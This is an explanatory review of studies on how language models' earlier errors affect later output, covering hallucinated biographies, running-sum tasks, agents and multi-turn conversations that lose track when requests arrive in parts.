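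Zhao and colleagues used error injection to test whether an early error causes later ones. They made the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography false (for example, by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth) and had the model continue from there. The second sentence was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. Over everything after the first sentence, accuracy was slightly higher with the false opening, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. In ordinary biographies, an error in one fact made an error in the next a little more likely, but had no detectable link with errors further on.

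The alterations were mild, since 83% of the facts in the altered openings were still correct and a wrong birthday has little bearing on a person's career. A false profession might have caused more errors. Still, if any early mistake were enough to set off a chain of later ones, some of those later mistakes should have appeared here.

Zhao and colleagues think the main cause of the decline is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. They compared 400-word biographies that covered only a person's early life or only their career with 400-word biographies that gave 200 words to each. The split biographies were more accurate (88.3% versus 86.0%). Since the length was the same, the difference probably comes from how much detail the model had to give on each topic.

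*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports a larger effect. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop is not strong evidence of snowballing, because substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors just as much. They had also chosen these answers because errors followed the first one, so almost any fresh continuation would probably have contained fewer. When asked the original question separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the first errors, at least, came from a lack of knowledge.

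Errors do spread in a task that doesn't depend on how many facts the model knows. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models translate long strings of DNA letters by a fixed rule (A becomes T, C becomes G, and the reverse). They then changed letters a model had already written and had it write the next letter again. Making correct letters wrong lowered the accuracy of the next letter, and correcting wrong ones raised it, though by less. Answer length had a separate effect, which levelled off after about 67 letters. One possible reason for the contrast with biographies is that a run of wrong letters resembles a different rule, which the model can continue, while a wrong birthday gives it no rule for inventing the next fact.

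### Average gap and spread

Chakrabarti proposes a mechanism for long factual answers, based on comparing a model with a stronger one. For each possible next token x, let p(x) be the model's probability and s(x) the stronger model's. Their disagreement about that token is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log s(x)

Averaging over the tokens the model might pick, in proportion to p, gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

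The first term on the right is the square of the average gap. The second measures how much the disagreement varies across candidate tokens.

Suppose a model is about to write a birth year, and treat each year as one token. It gives 1931, 1932 and 1933 probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, while the stronger model gives them 56.25%, 37.5% and 6.25%. The disagreements are −0.81, 0.29 and 1.39. Their average is 0.29 and their variance is 0.60, so variance accounts for most of the average squared disagreement of 0.69. The model may write a year to which the stronger model gives a high probability or one to which it gives a low probability, and everything after that has to follow from the year it wrote.

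Chakrabarti calls the spread "risk" and argues that it matters more in bigger models, because its share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7B to 49% at 14B. But the spread itself shrank, and its share rose only because the average gap shrank faster.

To test whether the spread causes false claims, he changed the model's probabilities as it wrote:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average gap. The squared term makes a token less likely the further its gap is from μ, and λ sets how strongly. The ν term keeps the average gap unchanged. In the birth-year example, halving the variance changes the probabilities to 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%. This lowers the probability of 1933, the stronger model's least likely year, and of 1931, its most likely, by the same amount, so the procedure does not simply give the model the stronger model's answer.

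The program did use the stronger model to decide when to act. It stepped in wherever the weaker model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's preferred token, about 16 to 48 times in a 256-token answer. Across six models from the three families, this cut the rate of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Answers stayed the same length and made about as many claims. Widening the spread brought no such benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which supports the idea that the spread matters.

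These are best-case figures, because Chakrabarti tried a range of settings for each model and reported the one that worked best. The Qwen3 and OLMo results also rest on only about twenty answers each. The method needs the stronger model to run at every step, and anyone who has that model could let it write the answer instead. Chakrabarti describes the results as a ceiling, not a practical method.

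The improvement may also have a simpler explanation, because the unaltered answers were sampled at temperature 1, which often picks unlikely tokens. In the birth-year example, lowering the temperature to about 0.39 would have changed the probabilities in exactly the same way. The two methods differ in general, but a comparison with unaltered sampling can't show how much of the improvement a lower temperature would have brought. Unlucky sampling can't fully explain why false claims cluster, though, because they also clustered under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In a smaller run on 32 prompts, false claims were still 1.4 to 2.1 times as common after a false claim as after a true one.

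In a second experiment, Chakrabarti narrowed the spread only between a false claim and the claim after it. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But he had picked cases in which the second claim was false, so any change to the model's choices could only improve the result. By his count, half the claims Qwen3-8B makes after a false one are true anyway. He did not run a control that disturbed the model by a similar amount without changing the spread.

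### Why detectors react less to follow-on claims

Many methods of detecting hallucinations rely on a model's uncertainty. One of them, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same prompt many times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy gives lower scores to false claims that directly follow another false claim than to the first false claim in a run. The scores were 28% to 34% lower in the four Qwen3 models he tested, and the follow-on claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

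His explanation is that the model's uncertainty jumps at the first false claim and then halves within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. The text after the false claim is fluent and easy to predict, so a detector that uses only the model's probabilities gets little signal from it.

The way he computed the scores suggests another reason. For each claim, a program sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt into those that supported it, those that contradicted it and those that did neither. The score is high when the answers fall into different groups. Suppose a model invents a novel and then names its publisher. Other answers that never mention the novel can neither support nor contradict the publisher, so they all land in the same group and the score is zero, as it would be if they had all confirmed the claim. Follow-on claims may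 therefore score low because they are too unusual to appear in other answers, not because the model has become sure of them.

Confidence scores are also poor at separating the right items in an answer from the wrong ones in other settings. In the tests by Amit and colleagues, which include the DNA task, many models' scores did little better than chance.

Chakrabarti's formula shows that the spread can't be calculated from the model's output probabilities alone, but this doesn't establish his stronger claim that the failure is "invisible to the model itself". Obeso and colleagues found that the network's internal activity carries information about which claims are false. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B to spot invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. Given one invented detail and one real one from the model's long answers, the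 classifier scored the invented one higher 87% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

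## A running sum kept over a hundred turns

With factual questions, it is hard to tell whether one error caused the next or the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided this problem with a task that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one of the words, and the model replies with the sum of the numbers so far. The model doesn't have to plan either, because the user chooses the words.

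Each turn is easy for the models, which made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Sinha and colleagues gave the full task to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

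### Scoring each turn separately

In a running total, one mistake normally makes every later total wrong, so a count of wrong totals can't show how often the model makes new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the model's own previous answer. Their *turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the change from one answer to the next is correct. Here is how that works in a made-up run:

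| Turn | Word | Its number | True total | Model's answer | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | +88 | right |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | −21 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | −64 | right |

The third answer is not the true total, but it counts as right because the model correctly subtracted 64 from its last answer. (Strictly applied, the same rule would penalise a model that wrote −7 and so repaired its mistake.)

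Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. It would have stayed level if the model were equally likely to make a mistake on every turn. The cause could be the growing context, which often makes models less accurate, or it could be self-conditioning. Ordinary runs can't separate the two, because later turns come with both a longer context and more mistakes in it.

### Rewriting the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long history from the effect of past mistakes by injecting errors. They replaced the model's past answers with their own in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every past answer is right, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 is probably due to length. Changing the share of wrong answers doesn't change the length of the history, so the mistakes must cause any further drop.

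Both causes lowered accuracy. Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Larger models handled long histories much better. Sinha and colleagues also tested three non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training): Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. After a flawless history, all three were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too became less accurate as the injected errors increased. Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as growing with model size. That may be partly because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history has more accuracy to lose than one that already makes mistakes.

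The new mistakes don't support the old ones, so they are not snowballed claims. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the new mistakes come from the same tendency that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt.

### Why thinking models held steady

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition with thinking switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

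Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked out each new turn independently. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning.

A model that ignores its earlier answers has to add up all the words again from the beginning. Thinking models can do long sums of this kind. When Sinha and colleagues sent many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not manage more than six, so at turn 100 they had little choice but to build on their last answer. (If the Qwen3 models did start again each time, Sinha and colleagues must have scored them against the true total, since their usual rule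 would count each repaired total as an error.)

On this reading, the thinking models avoided the earlier mistakes by not using the earlier answers. That works only when the context still holds everything needed to start again, and it may not carry over to harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that failed attempts in the context lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks across 11 models.

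Asking a non-thinking model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models stopped writing out their reasoning after a few turns if the earlier turns contained only answers, despite the instruction. Sinha and colleagues then used a program to write reasoning for every earlier turn, with faulty reasoning for the wrong answers. The models kept reasoning but still did worse as the error rate in the history rose.

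Results were mixed when models were told in each turn to verify their last total and, if necessary, recalculate it from the start. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, because they often made mistakes in the check itself.

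Removing old turns worked better. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. This suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, but it would not suit a task that depends on much earlier details. Deleting old turns also shortens the context as well as removing mistakes, so the result can't show how much the mistakes themselves mattered.

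### How much self-conditioning adds

A simple formula shows what to expect without self-conditioning. Suppose a model gets each turn right with probability p, whatever happened before. It then gets H turns in a row right with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is 69, so a model that is right 99% of the time has about an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake. At 99.5% accuracy, H is about 138, and at 99.9% about 693. A gain that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore multiply the length of task that a model can finish, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

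Self-conditioning does not change these figures, since they depend only on when the first mistake happens, and until then the context contains no mistakes to influence the model. So self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B usually made its first mistake within 15 turns. To fail that early, it must have averaged an error rate of at least 4.5% per turn while its history still contained no mistakes.

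What self-conditioning changes is the number of mistakes that follow the first. Take a model with a 1% error rate over 100 turns. It makes at least one mistake in 63% of runs, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Averaged over all runs, including those without a mistake, about 36.6 turns remain after the first one. If the error rate stays at 1%, the expected number of mistakes is

0.63 + 36.6 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0

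If the rate rises to 5% after the first mistake, the expected number is

0.63 + 36.6 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5

In both cases, 37% of runs contain no mistakes. The other runs contain 3.9 mistakes on average, up from 1.6.

In any one run of this example, the error rate jumps from 1% to 5% after the first mistake. Averaged over many runs, it rises smoothly from 1% at the first turn to about 3.5% at the hundredth, because more and more runs have had their first mistake. A gradual decline in average accuracy may therefore hide sudden drops at different turns in different runs.

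So self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate on a task that a single mistake ruins. It matters when the task can still succeed after a mistake, or when someone uses each answer separately. For example, an assistant that fills in a hundred independent forms would get more of them wrong because of it.

Real tasks don't fit the constant-rate formula exactly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need. (An *agent* is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web.) He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk probably falls as a task continues. This doesn't rule out self-conditioning, because an agent that is good at some tasks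 and bad at others will fail many of the ones it is bad at early, and the average risk among the remaining tasks will fall even if no single task gets safer.

### Carrying an old mistake without making new ones

A mistake can also last a long time without causing any others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long list of records with thinking switched off. Each reply had to include the number of records so far and some details of the current one. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

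Serval then changed one reply shortly after step 100 to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Each new count was one more than the last, so turn accuracy would have been perfect. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

A single reminder was less reliable. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, which made the model lose count in most runs. Just after the first error, Serval stated the true count once. Of the 15 runs with a counting error, four stayed correct from then on. In five, the model continued from its own wrong number despite the reminder. When the reminder came before every message, the model made no counting errors in any of the 20 runs, even with the irrelevant text. However, a program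 that could always supply the true count, as an experimenter can, would have little need for the model to keep it.

The same study suggests that errors can become more common late in a run even without self-conditioning. The model also had to spot records it had already seen, and Serval counted errors on this task only at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history. On one of the two machines used, the model made 3 such errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. The numbers are small, but the second machine gave almost the same result. After step 200, the model had a longer context and many more records to keep apart.

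### Ten wrong answers about apples and deserts

An earlier test of GPT-3.5, posted on the forum LessWrong, checked for an "incorrectness cascade", in which a model that has given wrong answers keeps giving them. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether apples are red or blue. Before the final question, the prompt included up to ten others, each with the wrong answer already filled in. At first the wrong answers seemed to have little effect. Unless instructed to answer incorrectly, GPT-3.5 got fewer than 15% of the final questions wrong.

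*i was wrong simulator theory is real* describes a bug that the author later found in the code. Chat models receive text with labels that mark who wrote it. The code had labelled the earlier answers "system", which marks the operator's instructions, instead of "assistant", which marks the model's own replies. Correcting the label changed the results completely. Under seven of the ten sets of instructions, GPT-3.5 made almost no errors after one or two wrong answers, but its error rate rose steadily to about 60% after ten. When the instructions told it to be as correct or incorrect as in its previous answers, the rate reached about 90% after four wrong answers.

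So the effect is strong, but the setting is unusual. After "blue" for apples and nine more answers like it, a model could reasonably treat the exchange as a game in which wrong answers are expected. Honest slips in a running sum don't suggest a game in the same way. The test also stopped after one new answer each time, so it never showed a model locking itself into a run of its own errors. (The title refers to *simulator theory*, the idea that a language model imitates whatever kind of writer its context suggests. Commenters pointed out that other theories predict the same result.)

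### Agents that repeat themselves

Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs in three tests of agents. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a text-based simulation. In WebShop, it buys things from a simulated online shop, and in GAIA, it answers questions that call for web searches and other tools. They estimated that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

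These percentages are rough. The notes covered only failed runs, and an agent may repeat a useless action because it has no better idea, whether or not its earlier attempts are in the context. Sinha and colleagues relied on the running sum because, they say, judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, but 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Differences in task difficulty could explain much of that gap.

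Wang and colleagues paused runs partway through and added one to three failed actions to the history, each with its error message. They did not change the simulated house or the number of actions the agent had left. One added failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Adding the same amount of neutral text also lowered the success rate, and the failures lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did.

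That is evidence of self-conditioning in an agent, but the effect is far smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a history that is 40% failures may contain many more than three. Still, anyone relying on the gap alone would greatly overestimate the effect of a few failures. Deleting the last failure raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These gains include the benefit of a shorter context, and the two deletion tests used different sets of runs, so the jump from one deletion to two is hard to interpret.

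In one of the best-known cases outside the laboratory, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the setup. The game takes far too many actions to keep in the context, so every 100 turns the program replaced the record of actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The context also held a list of current goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out mistakes.

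At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player has to bring him tea instead. Several times, Gemini concluded that it needed the tea, which does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The first mistake here was a mix-up between games, but false notes could make such mistakes last. Google calls it "context poisoning" when false statements about the game get into the summaries and goals. These statements took a long time to undo, and meanwhile Gemini pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. For instance, it considered walking in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move. The second copy of Gemini, which was meant to catch such errors, sometimes caused them.

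Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model, but thinking did not protect it here the way it protected the Qwen3 models in the running sum. One likely reason is that the summaries had replaced the detailed record. A model that doubts its total can add up the words again, but Gemini could not reread actions that the program had deleted. It could still discover that an item did not exist by looking at the screen and testing its beliefs through actions, but this is slower.

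No one ran the same game with the false notes removed, so we can't tell how many of the lost hours they caused. For a second run, Zhang tried to prevent the mistakes by telling Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Gemini avoided several of the false beliefs it had taken from other games, though Google suspects that the instruction also kept it from using some helpful knowledge.

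## Conversations where the request arrives in parts

In the running sum, the model had all the information it needed at each turn. Chatbot users, however, often begin with a rough request and add the details later. A model that answers the rough request has to guess the missing details, and its guesses are still in the context when the user provides the real details.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a request arrives in parts. They took 600 tasks from existing tests and split each request into short pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each of the others added a detail. Fifteen models received the tasks in three forms: the original request, a single message listing all the pieces as bullet points, and a conversation that revealed at most one piece per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user.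 A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left.

Four of the six kinds of task have answers that are either right or wrong: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools and solving arithmetic problems. The other two, captioning tables and summarising documents with citations, are scored on a scale.

Every model did worse on every kind of task when the request came in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39%. Models scored 95% as high with the bullet-point list as with the original request, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Thinking had protected the Qwen3 models in the running sum, but it did not help here, where the thinking models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61%.

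In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Translation was an exception. The same models translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they got it whole. Each new piece only added to the translation, so the models never had to change what they had already written.

### Ability and consistency

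Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each form and split the drop in score into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's score in its better runs (90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between its better and worse runs (90th percentile minus 10th). When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. They concluded that the models mostly became less consistent rather than less able.

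That conclusion depends partly on how the measures treat right-or-wrong tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole request at once, but in only six when the request arrives in pieces. Its 90th percentile score is 100 in both cases, so its aptitude is unchanged, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The figures therefore show that models can still solve most of these tasks some of the time, but not that randomness causes the failures.

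Turning down the randomness helps less when a request arrives in pieces. At temperature 0, the gap between better and worse runs shrank to 3 points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o-mini when they got the original request all at once. It stayed at about 30 points for both when the request came in pieces, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. Commercial models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

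### An early answer and its patches

One of the arithmetic problems is about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers later, ending with the melting rate.

In a made-up example of this error, the model divides 60 by 20 before the user mentions melting and answers 3 hours, which is correct given what it knows. When it learns about the melting, it keeps the 3 hours and adds 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in that time, for a new answer of 4.2 hours. But snowballs also melt during the extra 1.2 hours, so Jay has only about 50 after 4.2 hours. A model that started again from the full request could avoid the mistake by subtracting 8 from 20 first.

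(The 4.2 hours would not be a snowballed claim, since the model is building on its old answer and not defending it.)

In one conversation that Laban and colleagues recorded, Llama 3.1 8B had to work out the total calories in some pastries, and the right answer was 85,000. In its first reply, the model described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It later updated these invented details along with the real ones, and its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was half of the calculation.

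Early answers are associated with lower scores. On the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The early group did worse even though it had more chances to be right, since any correct attempt ended the conversation in success. But the two groups contain different problems and different mixes of models, so early answers may not explain the whole difference.

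A comparison of reply length is better controlled, because Laban and colleagues sorted ten runs of the same model on the same task by reply length. The runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. Tool calls were the only kind of task that did not fit this pattern. They suspect that long replies contain more guesses, but a conversation that is going badly could also produce longer replies.

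On the code, database and summary tasks, answers also grew longer with each attempt, starting at about the length of the model's answer to the whole request. Even working Python functions averaged 850 characters when the request came in pieces, compared with 668 when it came whole. This growth is consistent with models adding to their old answers without removing the parts based on wrong guesses.

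### Taking the model's replies away

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same six kinds of task with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Giving these models the request in parts lowered their scores by an average of 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1, with drops ranging from 0.137 (Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

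They then took 2,973 finished conversations and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long version and 0.069 with the short one, so the shorter context does not explain the gain.

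The small average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores on tool calls by 0.223 but lowered them on code by 0.133, and it lowered DeepSeek's average by 0.149. On the right-or-wrong tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because the model generated its last reply again. Still, the pattern suggests earlier replies often contain something useful, such as code that mostly works. A seventh is therefore the net effect, and bad replies may do more harm than that.

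Li and colleagues next replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", one at a time, and each time had the model rewrite everything that followed. They did this for 237 of the 977 conversations in which the model had failed after succeeding when given the whole request at once (or, on tasks with a scale, had scored at least 0.10 lower). They chose up to eight conversations for each combination of model and task before seeing any results. In 63.7% of the 237 conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the final score.

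That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because each conversation got about six tries. If simply rerunning a failed conversation fixed it one time in ten, six reruns would fix 47% of conversations at least once (1 − 0.9⁶). Conversations that have already failed outright also can't get any worse.

Li and colleagues went back to 40 of the Qwen3-14B conversations to separate the effect of replacing a reply from the effect of a rerun. At each position they regenerated everything after the chosen reply twice, once with that reply replaced and once with it unchanged. Replacement scored 0.085 higher on average. It gave a better result than the plain rerun at 57 positions, a worse one at 35 and the same one at 127. So some single replies affect the outcome, but most make no difference, and the 63.7% doesn't measure how often one bad reply was to blame.

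In the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies raised the score by 0.358 compared with rewriting the last reply with the history intact. This gain is much larger than 0.027 mainly because Li and colleagues had picked conversations that had gone wrong, where keeping the history had little benefit. For this one model at least, discarding the replies seems to be a good remedy after a failure, though the results on all 2,973 conversations cast doubt on doing so by default.

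### What real users' follow-ups need

Real conversations also contain changes of topic and comments on earlier answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations from public chat collections and had four models write replies with and without the chatbot's earlier replies in the context. GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

Leaving out the model's earlier replies lowered quality modestly overall. It made little difference to new, self-contained requests, which made up 36.4% of users' messages after the first. Follow-ups got worse responses: GPT-5 chose the version written without earlier replies only about 30% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Qwen3-4B. In one chat, a user asked for references and then complained that the second one was not working. Without its earlier list, a model can't identify which reference the user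 means.

In this main test, the earlier replies came from the original chats, so other models had written them. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw its own replies. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B and a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 model did better without those replies, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them.

One compromise was to replace each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. For three of the four models, this gave quality at least as good as keeping the full text. The model can still see what it has already covered, but the summary leaves out most of the detail it might copy. In one conversation, Qwen3 wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then supplied a different text that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract, and the model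 included both books again.

Claude Haiku 4.5 found carry-over of this general kind in about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. Huang and colleagues took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no carry-over in the new replies. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was close to guaranteed, since a model can hardly copy an error from a reply that has been removed.

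### Bad replies or unclear requests?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame elsewhere. They divide a model's task into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. Liu and colleagues argue that when a request arrives in pieces, the first factor stays about the same and the second gets worse. People leave things out, so the model assumes they mean what an average user would mean. It may also misread a new detail as approval of its last answer. On this view, guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness, and larger models will not solve the problem because the missing information is not in the conversation.

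Their remedy is a second model, the *Mediator*, which turns the conversation so far into one complete request and passes it to the model that answers. The Mediator follows a short list of rules that another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with the full requests behind them. These are the average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| Model | Whole request | In pieces | In pieces, with Mediator |
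|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the whole request, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The Mediator recovers more than half of the loss, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. The Mediator both clarifies what the user wants and removes the model's own earlier replies, since the answering model sees only the rewritten request. One of the Mediator's rules was to ignore the AI's responses when collecting the facts.

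The argument about missing information also applies only to the early turns. By the end, the user has normally supplied every piece, and models given the same pieces in a bullet-point list reached 95% of their usual score. If the model still misunderstands the request at that point, the cause must be how the conversation presents the pieces or what else it contains.

Another experiment by Laban and colleagues helps to separate these two possibilities. After giving the requirements in pieces, the user restated them all in one last message, and the model tried again with its earlier replies still in the context. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the requirements as a list in a new conversation. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4 for the list.

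Gathering the requirements in one place therefore recovered about half of the loss, although the extra attempt may account for some of that. The recovered half fits Liu and colleagues' account. The other half remained even though the last message contained the whole request, so something earlier in the conversation was still causing it, most likely the model's old answers.

The models and tasks differ, but Li and colleagues may have gained so little by removing the old answers because the requirements in their test were still scattered over many messages. An old answer, even a faulty one, may be the only place where the model has combined them. Once the user has restated everything, the old answer adds nothing useful and can only mislead the model.

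Models also seem to neglect what users say in the middle of a conversation, which may be a third source of the loss. In the summary task, new documents arrived at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns.

Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to gather everything the user has said so far, then pasting the result into a new conversation. This deals with all of the problems above by giving the model a clean start with a complete request.

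### Finding the entry that went wrong

Starting the conversation again can lose information unless someone gathers it first. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes keeping the conversation and repairing only the part that the assistant misunderstood. The method, Loci, needs a list of everything the user might want and a record of how the assistant interpreted each answer. Each interpretation rules out some of the possibilities. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates which interpretation wrongly ruled out what the user wanted.

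Suppose a traveller rejects the only flight that fits all three requirements the assistant has recorded. Of the three other flights, two conflict only with the recorded departure time, and one conflicts with both the recorded price and airline. Assume the assistant records a requirement correctly 90% of the time. A simple version of the calculation multiplies a flight's weight by 0.9 for each recorded requirement it fits and by 0.1 for each one it conflicts with. The first two flights get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 each, and the third gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.

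An entry's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to flights it rules out. The departure time scores 0.162/0.171, or about 0.95, while the price and the airline score about 0.05 each. Loci deletes an entry with a very high score, asks the user to confirm one with a moderate score, and continues if all the scores are low.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and interpreted the answers. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed another 8.1 interactions on average to reach the right answer. Checking the entries from the latest backwards took 20.2, and restarting took 41.8. In each of the four object categories, Loci took 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative.

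Morosini and colleagues also had Llama look for its own mistakes. When the method always asked the user to confirm the suspected entry, it needed 41% fewer interactions with Loci's ranking than with Llama's. The researchers suggest that whatever led the model to misread an answer may also stop it from noticing the misreading. A model of this size may also be poor at tracing errors in general, not just its own.

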